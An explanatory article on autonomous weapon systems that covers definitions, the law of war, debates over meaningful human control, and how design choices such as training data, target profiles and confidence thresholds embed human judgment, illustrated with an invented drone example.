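# Human judgment built into autonomous weapons and human control during an attack

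## Autonomous weapons and the points at which people act on them

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once a person has activated it, can select and engage (use force against) targets without further intervention by an operator. Some autonomous weapons are old and simple, while others rely on artificial intelligence (AI) to recognise targets.

Long before an autonomous weapon fires, designers set what counts as a target, testers decide how much error to accept, and commanders choose where and for how long the weapon may search. After activation, an operator may also be able to watch the weapon and stop it. Governments and campaigners have argued for more than a decade over how much human involvement the law should require. In November 2026, states meeting in Geneva gave their experts two more years to work on the rules, according to the news outlet Anews.

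### What makes a weapon autonomous

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), a humanitarian organisation that promotes the law of war, describes the mechanism in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, a position paper first published in October 2025. After activation, the weapon's sensors measure things such as heat, shape, speed, sound or radar signals. The weapon strikes when the readings fit a target profile, a stored description of a type of target, such as the infrared signature and speed of one kind of military vehicle. The person who activated the weapon does not choose which object will trigger the strike, and probably will not know exactly when or where it will happen.

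The U.S. Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09 Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) contains nearly the same definition. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) describes it as the common one in international discussion, although states still dispute the details. The definition depends on what happens after activation, so even crude technology can meet it. The ICRC counts mines as rudimentary autonomous weapons because the victim sets them off and nobody intervenes, but the U.S. directive excludes them. Autonomy in other functions is not enough to meet the ICRC's definition, which excludes a missile that steers itself or locks on to a target a person has already chosen.

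A remotely piloted drone also falls outside the definition of an autonomous weapon if a distant operator decides what to attack and when to fire. However, a drone can meet the definition for only part of a flight. Michael Horowitz, a professor who oversaw the Pentagon office that rewrote Directive 3000.09, told Schneider in *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth* that some Ukrainian weapons now have autonomy for the last kilometre, where jamming may cut the radio link. A person has still selected the target if the software only keeps the drone on the one its pilot picked. If the software searches a stored library for a new target after the link is lost, the drone is an autonomous weapon for that last kilometre.

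Software that only advises a commander differs from an autonomous weapon in that a person then decides whether to attack, and with what. *Stop Saying “AI”*, a 2026 paper, divides these decision-support systems into those that process intelligence and those that nominate or recommend targets. Such systems have drawn growing attention since 2023, and SIPRI's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* compares their effects on human decisions with those of autonomous weapons. One operation can involve both, as when a commander relies on advisory software to work out where an autonomous weapon should search.

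### The Phalanx gun

Autonomous weapons have been in service since the 1980s. The Phalanx is a radar-guided 20-millimetre gun that protects warships from missiles and aircraft that have got past the fleet's other defences. According to the U.S. Navy fact file *MK 15* (2021), the USS Coral Sea carried the first one in 1980. The Phalanx can search for, detect, evaluate, track and engage a threat by itself, then assess whether the threat has been destroyed. Against missiles and aircraft it fires 4,500 rounds a minute from a magazine of 1,550, enough for about 20 seconds of continuous fire.

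The case for automating close-in guns is speed. Horowitz told Schneider that if too many missiles are coming in at once, an operator can switch on the algorithm, and the gun will then target and hit them automatically. Nobody approves each burst, but the crew chooses when to switch the gun to that mode, and the ICRC notes that the user can cancel or suspend an attack when necessary.

Horowitz estimates that about 40 militaries have deployed autonomous weapons since the early 1980s. The ICRC finds that militaries typically use these weapons against missiles, radars and warships, mainly in places without civilians, and that an operator supervises almost all of them in real time. Many of the weapons are stationary. The ICRC also sees these limits loosening as militaries invest in swarms, in AI for targeting and in "loitering" munitions, which fly over an area until they find something to attack.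 Experience with ships' guns that fire at incoming missiles is therefore a poor basis for judging weapons that search a stretch of countryside.

### In, on and out of the loop

Much of the debate sorts weapons by a person's place in a "loop", the cycle of finding a target, selecting it and firing. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), written for members of the US Congress, matches three labels to the categories of American policy:

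- With a human *in the loop*, an operator selects an individual target or a specific group of targets, and the weapon engages only those. The Pentagon's term is "semi-autonomous".
- With a human *on the loop*, the weapon selects and engages targets while an operator monitors it and can halt it.
- With the human *out of the loop*, the weapon selects and engages targets with no further intervention.

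The U.S. Department of Defense counts supervised weapons as a kind of autonomous weapon, while the primer contrasts the two. The Department's usage fits the definition better, because a supervised weapon can fire without anyone's approval. A Phalanx in automatic mode is therefore autonomous even when a sailor is "on the loop", ready to switch it off.

The labels "in the loop" and "on the loop" are a weak measure of how much control people have during a strike. Horowitz described to Schneider a radar-guided missile that a pilot fires after judging that an enemy radar is a legitimate target. The missile flies some distance unsupervised, then turns on its seeker, detects a radar and destroys it, even though the radar might be on top of a school. This missile is classed as "in the loop" because the pilot chose the target. The Phalanx crew are only "on the loop" because they chose no particular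 target, yet they can stop their gun in the middle of an attack.

An operator's choice of target can also become outdated while the weapon is in flight. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, imagines a brigade that launches a drone swarm against a tank formation that aerial reconnaissance detected 20 minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered for cover. It is unclear whether the drones may search for individual tanks that supposedly belonged to the formation. If they do, the swarm has arguably moved from "in the loop" towards "out of the loop" without any change to its hardware or software.

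The labels also leave out everything before the final cycle, which is a larger gap. The UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR (2022), lists three kinds of control over autonomous weapons: control of the weapon's parameters, control of the environment of use, and control through human–machine interaction during use. The loop labels cover only the third. A weapon with a narrow target profile over empty sea and one with a loose profile over a city can both be "out of the loop", although the second is much more dangerous to civilians. American policy is broader than the labels. It requires human judgment over the use of force, but the Congressional Research Service (2026) wrote in a separate note that this does not mean a human in the loop.

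### From design to strike

The full process has ten stages: design, training data, testing, weapons review, mission planning, activation, search, selection, engagement and strike. States have discussed the whole process for years. The 2018 report of the Geneva expert group, which meets under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, covered human–machine interaction in development, deployment and use, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on LAWS adopts 2018 report*.

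In *design*, engineers choose the sensors and write the target profile. A mistake in the profile can make a weapon fail even if everything else works. The ICRC compares a weapon triggered by the signature of one type of enemy submarine with a weapon meant for utility trucks that soldiers have taken over. A merchant ship is unlikely to trigger the first, but fleeing civilians may be driving the same trucks the second is meant to hit. Better sensors would not help much, because the sensors would already be detecting the trucks correctly.

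Weapons that use machine learning need *training data*, the examples from which software derives its own rules for recognising a target. Horowitz described to Schneider algorithms that developers train on a very specific set of data, such as images of Russian tanks. Older weapons often don't need training data, because programmers wrote their rules directly. *Testing* then shows how the weapon performs in warlike conditions, including jamming and decoys, and someone has to decide whether the remaining errors are tolerable.

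The *weapons review* determines whether international law would prohibit a new weapon in some or all circumstances. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires states that have joined the protocol to make this determination. Reviewers consider the weapon's normal or expected use and cannot examine each later mission. In the ICRC's reading, a modification that alters how the weapon functions requires a new review, and a software update can be such a modification.

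In *mission planning*, the commander decides what to attack at a particular place and time, studies what else is in the area, and limits the weapon's movement and running time. A person then carries out the *activation*. During the *search*, the weapon's sensors scan the surroundings. *Selection* is the identification of a particular object to attack. *Engagement* begins when the weapon applies force to that object, and the *strike* is the impact. For a gun, these last steps take moments. With a slower munition, an operator with a working link may have time to call off the attack between engagement and strike.

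Decisions made in the early stages last a long time. The U.S. Navy first installed one Phalanx variant in 1999 and still listed it as current in 2021, though it has upgraded the guns continuously. A sailor who switches on a Phalanx may be relying on choices that engineers made before the sailor joined the navy.

### Three rules from the law of war

International humanitarian law (IHL), the law that governs conduct in armed conflict, applies to autonomous weapons as it does to other weapons. The three IHL rules that matter most for an attack appear in Additional Protocol I. The ICRC also regards them as customary law, which binds states whether or not they have joined the treaty.

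*Distinction* means that attackers must tell civilians from combatants and civilian objects from military ones, and may direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives. Civilians lose their protection only while they take a direct part in the fighting. Soldiers who are surrendering, or who are defenceless because of wounds or sickness, are also protected. An object is a military objective if its nature, location, purpose or use makes an effective contribution to military action, and its destruction, capture or neutralisation offers a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. A tank is military by nature, but a hotel becomes a military objective only through something like lodging troops, and it can become civilian again when they leave.

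*Proportionality* prohibits an attack on a lawful target if the attacker should expect harm to civilians or civilian objects that is excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage. This depends on the surroundings as much as on the target, so a missile launcher may be lawful to strike in an empty field but not beside a crowded block of flats, even though it would match a target profile equally well in both places.

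*Precautions in attack* are the steps an attacker must take to spare civilians. Attackers must do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective, a duty called target verification. They must choose weapons and methods that limit civilian harm, and give effective warning of attacks that may affect civilians unless circumstances do not permit it. If they learn that the target is not military or that the harm would be excessive, they must also take all feasible steps to cancel or suspend the attack. "Feasible" means practicable given the military and humanitarian considerations. Additional Protocol I places some of these duties on "those who plan or decide upon an attack", and the ICRC concludes that people remain answerable for them even when machines carry out technical tasks.

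### An invented example: the drone and the air-defence vehicles

In this invented example, an army wants to destroy an enemy's air-defence vehicles, whose missiles threaten its aircraft. It sends a drone to search a 10 km by 10 km area for two hours and strike the vehicles it finds. The drone compares what its sensors detect with a stored target profile and can strike without approval. An operator has a radio link to the drone, but enemy jamming may cut it.

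The drone resembles a munition that Horowitz told Schneider is now feasible. That munition would fly to an area, turn on its seeker and check one image after another until it found a tank of the right type. Air-defence vehicles are also a relatively easy case in law because they are military by nature. People still make many decisions before the drone strikes anything.

| Stage | What people decide |
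|---|---|
| Design | Whether to build a drone that selects its own targets; which sensors to fit; which vehicles the target profile covers; how close a match must be; what the drone does if a match is doubtful or the link fails; what the operator can see and stop |
| Training data | Which vehicles to record, and in what weather, terrain and camouflage; which lookalikes to include, such as civilian lorries; how to label each example |
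| Testing | Which conditions, decoys and jamming to try; how many wrong strikes and missed vehicles to accept; when the evidence is sufficient |
| Weapons review | Whether the drone is lawful in its expected use; what conditions to attach; whether to approve it for service |
| Mission planning | Whether to attack here at all; whether another weapon would endanger fewer civilians; which intelligence to trust; where the borders of the area run; when the two hours start; which places are off limits; how many strikes to allow; whether the expected civilian harm would be excessive; who supervises |
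| Activation | Whether the intelligence still holds; whether to launch, wait or cancel |
| Search, selection, engagement | Whether to redirect or stop the drone, if the link works and somebody is watching |

When activating the drone, the commander does not know which vehicle it will strike or what will be next to that vehicle. A lorry travelling at 50 km/h can cross the 100-square-kilometre area in 12 minutes, so the traffic there could change many times during the two hours.

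## What separates embedded judgment from control during an attack

In the drone example, people make most of their decisions before activation. *Embedded judgment* means the human decisions, fixed before activation in a weapon's design, testing or mission settings, that govern what the weapon later does. *Control during an attack* means a person's ability to approve, watch, redirect or stop the weapon between activation and the strike. People can exercise both judgment and control before and after activation, though the names can wrongly suggest that judgment happens only before it and control only after.

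### Judgment and control, before and after activation

Judgment is assessing a situation and deciding what to do about it. Control is the power to make the weapon do something or not do it. A person can have one without the other. The US government's *Human-Machine Interaction in the Development, Deployment and Use of Emerging Technologies* (2018), a working paper for the Geneva expert group, describes an operator who can control every aspect of a weapon but exercises little or no judgment, pressing a button by reflex whenever the weapon recommends a strike.

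The reverse is also possible. Suppose jamming blocks the operator's commands to the drone but lets the drone's video through. The operator may see a bus stop beside a missile launcher, conclude that the drone should not fire, and be unable to stop it from firing.

| | Before activation | After activation |
|---|---|---|
| Judgment | Engineers decide which vehicles belong in the target profile. The commander decides that the expected civilian harm would not be excessive. | The operator studies the video and decides that an object is a civilian lorry, or that a bus is too close to a launcher. |
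| Control | The commander sets a boundary, a two-hour limit and a maximum number of strikes, which the drone's software enforces. | The operator redirects the drone, calls off a strike or orders the drone home. |

A judgment made before activation affects the drone only if the weapon is set up to carry it out. If the commander decides to spare a clinic but nobody programs the drone to treat it as off limits, the drone may still fire there. Likewise, an operator's power to stop the drone protects people only if the operator notices a reason to use it.

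Timing also changes what people can know. Engineers and lawyers may have months, but they have to judge types of vehicle and situation. The operator can look at one vehicle and its surroundings, perhaps for a few seconds over a poor link. The Geneva expert group's recent wording leaves room for both kinds of involvement. *Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) reports that the group has moved from "meaningful human control" to "context-appropriate human judgement and control".

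### Four readings of "the point of attack"

A rule requiring human judgment "at the point of attack" would have to specify which moment that is. Suppose the commander activates the drone at 14:00. The software selects a vehicle at 15:10, the drone releases a missile at 15:11, and the missile hits 20 seconds later.

If the point of attack is activation, any autonomous weapon that a person switches on can meet the rule. The rule would then govern only how well informed the commander's decision was. In this case, the commander makes that decision 71 minutes before the drone launches the missile.

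If the point of attack is *selection*, a person has to judge the particular vehicle, which would rule out the drone's normal way of working. An army could comply only by having an operator confirm each vehicle, in effect making the drone semi-autonomous.

Choosing *release* would let the software pick the vehicle, provided a person could assess its choice before the drone used force. The drone's operator would have a minute to do this if the link worked, but the crew of a Phalanx in automatic mode would have almost no time.

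*Impact* is the most demanding reading, since somebody would have to be able to call off the missile in flight. Many ordinary weapons would fail this test, including artillery shells, which nobody can recall once they are fired.

The word "attack" is as vague as "point". If the drone destroys three vehicles in two hours, it may have carried out one attack on three targets or three separate attacks. Real weapons raise the same problem over longer periods. According to *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems* (Amoroso and Tamburrini, 2021), Israel's Harpy NG can fly over an assigned area for up to nine hours, looking for enemy radars without needing an operator to intervene. The legal duty to cancel or suspend an attack makes sense only if an attack lasts long enough for somebody to learn something new, but the duty doesn't specify how long an attack may last.

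### McFarland: software as human control

Tim McFarland, who studies the law on autonomous weapons, argued in a 2018 post on an ICRC blog that people do not give up control when they activate one. The ICRC does not treat the blog's posts as its own position. McFarland described an autonomous weapon as a weapon connected to a computer that runs software written by people. The software may contain fixed steps or a method for learning from the surroundings. Either way, unless the weapon malfunctions, what people wrote determines when it attacks and how it responds to changes.

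McFarland therefore concludes that an army chooses between a human decision made "live" during the attack and a decision process that people specified earlier, and that nobody hands a decision to a machine. He accepts that the nature of the human decision may change. An operator might still pick individual targets, or might make only a broad, policy-like decision and rely on the software to apply it to each target.

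McFarland is right that the drone has no intentions of its own and that the person who activates it has decided something. However, he infers that people control what the weapon does because people wrote its software. That inference fails when software behaves in a way that nobody chose. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) describes a program that learned to tell photographs of wolves from those of huskies. It sorted new pictures correctly, but by detecting snow, which was in the background of most of the wolf pictures. People had written the learning program and supplied the photographs, but nobody had decided that snow meant "wolf".

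Something similar could happen with the drone. If most of the air-defence vehicles in the training images were under camouflage netting, the software might learn to detect netting, and the drone might fire at a farm lorry parked under a net. Human choices would have caused that strike at every stage, but nobody would have controlled whether the drone attacked farm lorries. McFarland's exception for malfunctions does not obviously cover this case, because the software would be running as written.

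Writing the software makes people a cause of what the weapon does, but it doesn't by itself give anyone control. For control, someone must also be able to foresee roughly what the weapon will do and make it do something else. The boundary of the search area meets both conditions, since the commander knows what it does and could have drawn it elsewhere. A learned target profile meets them only to the extent that testers have found out what the software responds to.

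McFarland defines meaningful human control as whatever measures, human or technical, ensure that an operation follows the commander's intent and the law, so software counts only if it helps ensure this. He argues that armies should use autonomy only as far as they can show that the weapon stays within those limits. A reader asked how programmers could control a weapon that kept learning. McFarland answered that developers would have to restrict in advance what it could learn, and he left open whether each significant new behaviour would need its own legal review. On this view, whether a weapon is under human control depends mainly on evidence of how it behaves and very little on the fact that humans wrote its code.

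By 2022, McFarland was giving more weight to intervention. His *Minimum levels of human intervention in autonomous attacks*, a summary of a journal article from that year, separates direct measures such as aiming and pulling a trigger from the wider system of weapons reviews, training and rules of engagement. The people responsible for an attack need enough information about it, and enough ability to affect the weapon as circumstances change, to meet their legal duties. He does not think this always requires a live link. Armies already use missiles that nobody can steer in flight and mines that lie unsupervised for long periods. But he warns that automated systems tend to fail in situations their developers did not prepare them for, and that a failure can continue if nobody can intervene.

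### Article 36: control over individual attacks

The phrase "meaningful human control" goes back to *Killer Robots* (2013), a policy paper by Article 36, a British campaign group that shares its name with the treaty rule on weapons reviews. The paper responded to a 2011 UK Ministry of Defence doctrine note, which described a hypothetical unmanned aircraft that reports possible targets to a supervisor. The ministry wrote that letting the aircraft fire based on its own sensors would be "only a small technical step". It considered such attacks legal if the system properly assessed the relevant legal principles.

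Article 36 objected that the rules of war depend on people who are free to break them and choose to comply. It asked for meaningful human control over *individual attacks*. Under this standard, the operator and planners need adequate information about the target area, the weapon's effects and why any object was suggested as a target. A person must start the attack by a positive action, and the people involved must be accountable for the outcome. Article 36 also anticipated an argument like McFarland's. It conceded that somebody will always set certain parameters of a weapon's mission, but said that this alone is "clearly not sufficient human control".

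Richard Moyes, the group's managing partner, developed the idea in a background paper for the Geneva talks, Article 36 (2016). He and McFarland both start from the premise that machines do not make legal decisions. McFarland infers that humans still make the decision, only earlier. Moyes instead concludes that a person must make a legal judgment about an attack on a specific military objective in the circumstances at the time, and must have enough control to act on that judgment. He argues that programming this capacity into a machine would mean abandoning human legal agency. Shany and Shereshevsky (2025), in *Programmed to Obey*, go further and oppose autonomous weapons even if the weapons follow the rules better than people do.

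Moyes treats activation as the main point at which human judgment and action come together, and does not ask for a person to approve every shot. A weapon that runs for longer may also need some means of timely intervention, because the commander's information goes out of date. He reasons that, in places of equal complexity, a larger area and a longer running time make the outcome harder to predict and so reduce control. The commander in the drone example could therefore gain some control without a better radio link by limiting the drone to 15 minutes and four square kilometres, instead of two hours and a hundred square kilometres.

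This position is weakest on how large a single attack can be. Article 36 accepts that one attack can include several strikes on several objects, but insists that it must be limited in space and time. Otherwise, armies could use autonomy to stretch one "attack" over a whole campaign and make only one legal judgment for all of it. But the paper gives no figures for these limits. Strikes on three launchers parked together would presumably count as one attack. If the drone hits one launcher at 14:10 and another nine kilometres away at 15:50, a commander could still call the mission one attack, while a critic could insist that somebody should have made a new judgment in between.

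Many people who took up the phrase dropped the part about attacks. UNIDIR's *Considering how Meaningful Human Control might move the discussion forward* warned that the shortened version could refer to control over weapons, over their critical functions or over individual attacks. The vagueness probably helped the phrase spread. Amoroso and Tamburrini credit its success partly to "constructive ambiguity", which can help states with different positions negotiate, and partly to how people without technical knowledge can understand it.

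One common reading of "meaningful human control" is that a person must physically operate the weapon. Hepworth and colleagues read it this way and criticise the phrase because, they say, it implies machines with little autonomy and people who micromanage them. They prefer "meaningful human command", after the military practice in which a commander sets the intent and the acceptable risk and leaves subordinates to decide how to proceed. But Heather Roff, who worked with Moyes on the concept from 2014, rejects the physical reading in the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law's *Magnifying human confusion*. No weapon since the sling has been under physical control after its release, and she says that meaningful human control always meant processes and rules that people create and govern.

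Roff also thinks that "meaningful human control" and the American phrase "appropriate human judgment" amount to the same thing, since both place the legal duties on people. That is true of meaningful control as Article 36 describes it, because the description includes people's legal decision-making and moral reasoning about each attack. But an operator who approves every strike by reflex has control in the narrower sense of power over the weapon, without exercising judgment.

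### Trabucco: a chain of judgments

In Just Security's *Embedded Human Judgment in the Age of Autonomous Weapons*, the legal scholar Lena Trabucco treats human control as a series of judgments that designers, commanders and operators make over the life of a weapon, rather than as a single decisive moment. The article draws on her three-part series in the journal *International Law Studies*, which begins with the design and development stage.

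Trabucco argues that the limits commanders set can matter more than a last-minute intervention. Operators guide the weapon, observe it and terminate its attacks. She points out that in some ways they have the least control of the three groups, although public debate often treats them as the ultimate safeguard. She wants states to specify who makes each judgment, and when, instead of offering vague assurances that people are in control.

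She calls all of these judgments "embedded", including the operator's. The definition above is narrower and covers only decisions fixed before activation. Her usage fits the idea of a continuous chain but obscures a practical difference. If the radio link fails, the drone still carries the engineers' target profile and the commander's boundary, but the operator's judgment can no longer affect it.

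Trabucco explains where people act more clearly than how much they must do. She doesn't say whether excellent testing and a tight search area can make up for having no operator, or what would make control "meaningful" in practice. The chain between human judgment and the outcome can also become too long. Davidovic (2026), in *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?*, accepts that people may exercise judgment before deployment and reports growing agreement on this. But she proposes that, at a minimum, human judgment must be one of the main things we would mention to explain why a particular outcome happened.

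The drone could meet this standard. It struck a particular vehicle because the vehicle matched the engineers' profile and was inside the area the commander had drawn. Davidovic's criticism concerns a different technology, agents built on large language models that combine battlefield data and help manage the fighting. Such an agent can break an order into smaller goals, reorder them as the situation changes and draw on its memory of earlier events. She argues that although people would still have made decisions at every stage, neither the developers' intentions nor the commander's would be enough to explain why one target was hit and another was not.

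### Tracing and tracking

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven offer a theory of meaningful human control that does not require live intervention. They adapt it from the philosophy of moral responsibility, in which people are responsible for an action if it comes from a way of deciding that is their own and responds to reasons. The theory has two necessary conditions, tracing and tracking.

*Tracing* requires that at least one person who designs or uses the weapon be in a position to understand what it can do and what effects it may have. The same person must also be in a position to understand that others may rightly hold them responsible for those effects. Similarly, a drunk driver may be unable to control the car at the moment of a crash, yet we trace responsibility back to the earlier decision to drink.

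Trabucco's chain can fail this condition even if there is a well-meaning person at every link. A drone's programmers might know its limits very well but feel no responsibility for its use, because they expect commanders to take care of that. The commanders might accept responsibility but overestimate the drone, because nobody has trained them properly. Nobody would then have both the knowledge and the sense of responsibility, so Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven conclude that the weapon would be outside meaningful human control.

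*Tracking* requires the whole system, people and machines together, to respond to the human moral reasons that matter in the circumstances. Whether a system meets this requirement depends partly on what it would do if the circumstances were different. If children were near the launcher, the system would have to detect them, and if their presence gave the commander a reason not to strike, it would have to hold fire. *Realising Meaningful Human Control Over Automated Driving Systems* contrasts this with engineering theories of control, which focus on the causal link between a controller and a machine. Tracking mainly concerns whether the machine's behaviour changes with its controllers' reasons. The program that detected snow fails this test because it would label a husky in the snow a wolf.

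A system can meet both conditions even if no operator decides on each attack shortly before it happens, though some critics of autonomous weapons consider such an operator essential. The distance in time and space between the person and the strike does not matter in itself. The weapon also does not have to cope with every setting. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven suggest that a self-driving car that cannot deal safely with cyclists might remain under control if it had a separate lane. The military equivalent is to use a limited weapon only where difficult cases are unlikely, as when a ship's gun fires at missiles over open sea. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven did not think the robots of 2018 could track the relevant reasons in an unstructured environment without supervision.

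Meaningful human control, as the theory defines it, does not guarantee a lawful attack. A commander who knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon to carry out an unlawful attack may satisfy both of the theory's conditions, because the weapon does what the commander wants and the commander understands it. Kozlovski (2025), in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, adds that reasons do not always favour a single course of action. Two conscientious commanders could disagree about whether destroying a launcher justifies the risk to a nearby family. Designers who wanted the drone to track human reasons would then have to decide whose answer it should follow.

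Tracking also restores some of the need for a live link. Good sensors and software might let the drone respond to a bus if its designers anticipated one. But if the two sides agree a ceasefire at 15:00, the commander's reasons change in a way that the drone's cameras cannot detect. The drone will keep searching for targets until 16:00 unless somebody can contact it.

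## How designers and testers build judgment into a weapon

Designers and testers determine most of the drone's behaviour through decisions such as which pictures to collect and what test score to accept, but no designer could have programmed the 15:00 ceasefire into it.

### Training examples and labels

Developers who train a weapon to recognise targets first decide what it should destroy. They then assemble thousands or tens of thousands of images of that type of object, according to UNIAN's *Україна "дарує" союзникам 5 мільйонів відео з війни для навчання ШІ*, a Ukrainian summary of New York Times reporting from November 2026. The reporting is about Avengers Labs, a platform on which Ukraine lets companies train military AI with footage from the war. The platform holds 5 million annotated frames showing tanks, artillery, air-defence systems, infantry and drones, according to the Ministry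 of Defence of Ukraine's *Ukrainian defense companies to train their own AI models*.

Choosing training examples means judging the conditions in which the weapon will fight. Companies using Avengers Labs can ask for footage of tanks in winter or lorries at night, and a company that picks only winter footage has in effect assumed that the weapon will be used in winter. Slovo i Dilo's *Украина открывает союзникам доступ к более 5 млн видео с поля боя* (2026) reports a warning from Kateryna Bondar, a researcher at the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, that the Ukrainian data may work less well in wars fought with other equipment. The examples also have to include things the weapon should spare. If engineers collect thousands of pictures of air-defence vehicles and none of farm lorries, the drone's software has little basis for telling the two apart.

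Designers judge which differences matter when they choose the labels for a model. *Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition* (2026) tested how well publicly available models find people and vehicles in military settings. The researchers merged cars, buses, tanks and trucks into a single class, "vehicle", to evaluate models trained on civilian pictures. That was reasonable for the study, but a weapon with the same labels couldn't distinguish a bus from a tank, however good its camera.

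The people who label the examples may have no contact with those who use the weapon. An interviewee in Grigutsch's *Die menschliche Aufsicht über Militär-KI erodiert* said that companies outsource labelling for military drones to gig workers in poorer countries, who could end up training autonomous weapons without knowing it. Software also does some of the labelling. For *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing*, Stein, Eker and colleagues (2026) had a detection model draw boxes around military vehicles in AI-edited pictures, then corrected its mistakes by eye.

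In Ukraine, the ministry supplies the annotated footage and private companies train the models. British companies cannot download the dataset, according to *Ukraine’s deadly AI training platform for drone tech opens to UK companies* (Livingstone, 2026), and UNIAN adds that companies have no direct access to the videos. This keeps the footage secure, but it also makes it harder for a company's engineers to notice a flaw in the data, such as most of the launchers being under camouflage netting.

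### The target profile

The target profile translates a legal category into something sensors can measure. The ICRC wants the profile to fit the definition of a military objective, but warns that nobody can reduce this definition entirely to a formula, because applying it takes judgment about values and context.

The translation is fairly safe for air-defence vehicles but much less safe for "lorries at night", because a thermal image does not show whether a lorry is carrying ammunition or fleeing civilians. "Infantry" is harder still, since a soldier about to surrender may look the same as one about to shoot. The ICRC considers it difficult, if not impossible, to use generalised profiles against people lawfully, because human behaviour in war varies too much.

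According to UNIAN, a category on the Avengers Labs menu, such as "tanks", can become an item on the weapon's own menu. A soldier selects it and launches the drone. The soldier may take "tanks" to mean only enemy tanks, but the software responds to anything that resembles the examples under that label. Most AI drones now in use still require a pilot to confirm the target, but Russia and Ukraine have both used small numbers of fully autonomous attack drones.

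Military officials usually decide which targets a weapon is meant to attack, and engineers decide which measurements represent those targets. Trabucco argues in Just Security that unless legal advisers take part from the beginning, armies in effect leave important questions of legal compliance to technical design choices.

### The confidence threshold

Recognition software usually gives each possible match a score, and designers set the score at which the weapon may engage. Suppose, for simplicity, that the score is an accurate probability, *p*, that the object is a lawful target. If the drone fires, the expected cost is the chance of a mistake multiplied by the harm of a mistake, or (1 − *p*) × C(wrong strike). If the drone holds fire, the expected cost is *p* × C(missed target). Firing has the lower expected cost only if

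*p* > C(wrong strike) / [C(wrong strike) + C(missed target)]

If the designers consider a wrong strike as bad as a missed target, the drone should engage at any probability above 50%. The threshold rises to 90% if they consider a wrong strike nine times as bad, and to 99% if they consider it 99 times as bad.

Choosing the threshold is therefore a value judgment. Tests can show how many mistakes of each kind the drone makes at a given setting, but not how many escaped launchers would be as bad as one destroyed civilian lorry. An engineer who leaves the setting at the software's default of 50% is still making that judgment, perhaps without noticing.

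The formula also assumes that somebody knows how much harm a wrong strike or a missed target would cause. A lorry may be empty or carry a family, and a launcher may have a full load of missiles or none, so a single threshold has to use some average of these cases. The law of war also does not allow an army to accept wrong strikes in exchange for enough military advantage, since attackers may never direct an attack at civilians. The formula can help designers think about uncertainty, but they cannot use it to work out how much certainty the law requires, and the law gives no percentage.

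Software scores are also often not accurate probabilities. Of the objects that a drone scores at 0.9, far fewer than 90% may be targets, especially in unfamiliar conditions. Bad weather can lower the scores of real targets. *Beyond Clear Skies* (2026) compared synthetic pictures of drones in clear weather with pictures of the same scenes in bad weather. Snow raised the share of drones that a detector missed by 15.8 percentage points, and fog by 12.7, while false alarms were not the main problem. An army could lower the threshold for winter, but this would produce more false matches, so the army would have to decide again how to weigh false matches against missed targets.

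### The same drone in two places

Suppose the drone recognises 95% of real targets and falsely matches 2% of other objects. The reliability of a match then depends on the base rate, which is the share of targets among the objects the drone inspects.

| Out of 1,000 objects inspected | Half are targets | 2% are targets |
|---|---|---|
| Real targets | 500 | 20 |
| Real targets the drone matches | 475 | 19 |
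| Other objects | 500 | 980 |
| Other objects the drone matches | 10 | 19.6 |
| Share of matches that are right | 98% | 49% |

The first column might describe a military convoy on a closed road, and the second a rural district with normal traffic. The drone has the same sensors, software and threshold in both settings, but about half of its matches in the rural district are wrong because there are far more harmless objects it can misclassify.

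If the designers believe that a wrong strike is nine times as bad as a missed target, they should want at least 90% of matches to be right. The drone meets this standard on the closed road but not in the rural district. To meet it there, the share of other objects that the drone falsely matches would have to fall from 2% to about 0.2%. Designers therefore cannot judge whether an error rate is acceptable without assuming something about where commanders will use the weapon.

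Published error rates can be hard to interpret for the same reason. One company that uses the Ukrainian data said its model had fewer than 5% false positives during training, according to Slovo i Dilo. This could mean that almost 5% of harmless objects trigger a match. In that case, if the model recognises 95% of targets and 2% of objects are targets, only about 28% of its matches would be right. It could also mean that fewer than 5% of the matches were wrong, but that figure would apply only to the mix of objects in the company's data. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine reports that a detection system trained on its footage finds 70% of enemy targets in video from drones. This implies that the system misses 30%, but doesn't show how often it marks something harmless.

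### When sensors disagree

Suppose the drone has a camera and an infrared sensor. The camera image matches a launcher, but the infrared image does not, perhaps because the object is a wooden decoy or a launcher whose engine has been off all night. Engineers have to decide in advance what the drone does in that case.

The rule for combining the two sensors can matter more than the quality of either one. Suppose each sensor recognises 95% of targets and falsely matches 2% of other objects, and their errors are independent. If the drone needs *both* sensors to match, it recognises about 90% of targets and falsely matches only 0.04% of other objects. In the rural district, about 98% of its matches would be right. If *either* sensor is enough, the drone recognises almost every target, but only about 34% of its matches there would be right.

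Real sensors do not make mistakes independently. A good decoy can be shaped like a launcher and have a heater inside, and the ICRC points out that enemies will try to deceive autonomous weapons. Requiring both sensors to agree would therefore help less than one would expect from these numbers, although it would still favour sparing civilians over hitting every target.

Engineers can also have the drone refer doubtful cases to the operator. Suppose a wrong strike counts as 99 units of harm, a missed target as 1, and the delay from asking as 0.2. If the operator always gives the right answer, asking is worthwhile whenever the probability of a lawful target is between 20% and 99.8%, which would cover most doubtful cases. A less reliable operator would narrow this range. The engineers also have to judge whether the drone should fire or hold fire if jamming blocks the operator's reply.

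### The operator's screen

Interface designers decide what information the operator sees. UNIAN describes a system that draws a red rectangle around the tiny figure of a person hiding among trees, which the operator might otherwise miss. But the rectangle does not show how strong the match is, what else the object might be, or how old the picture is. Designers could add this information, though an operator with seconds to respond may not be able to take it in.

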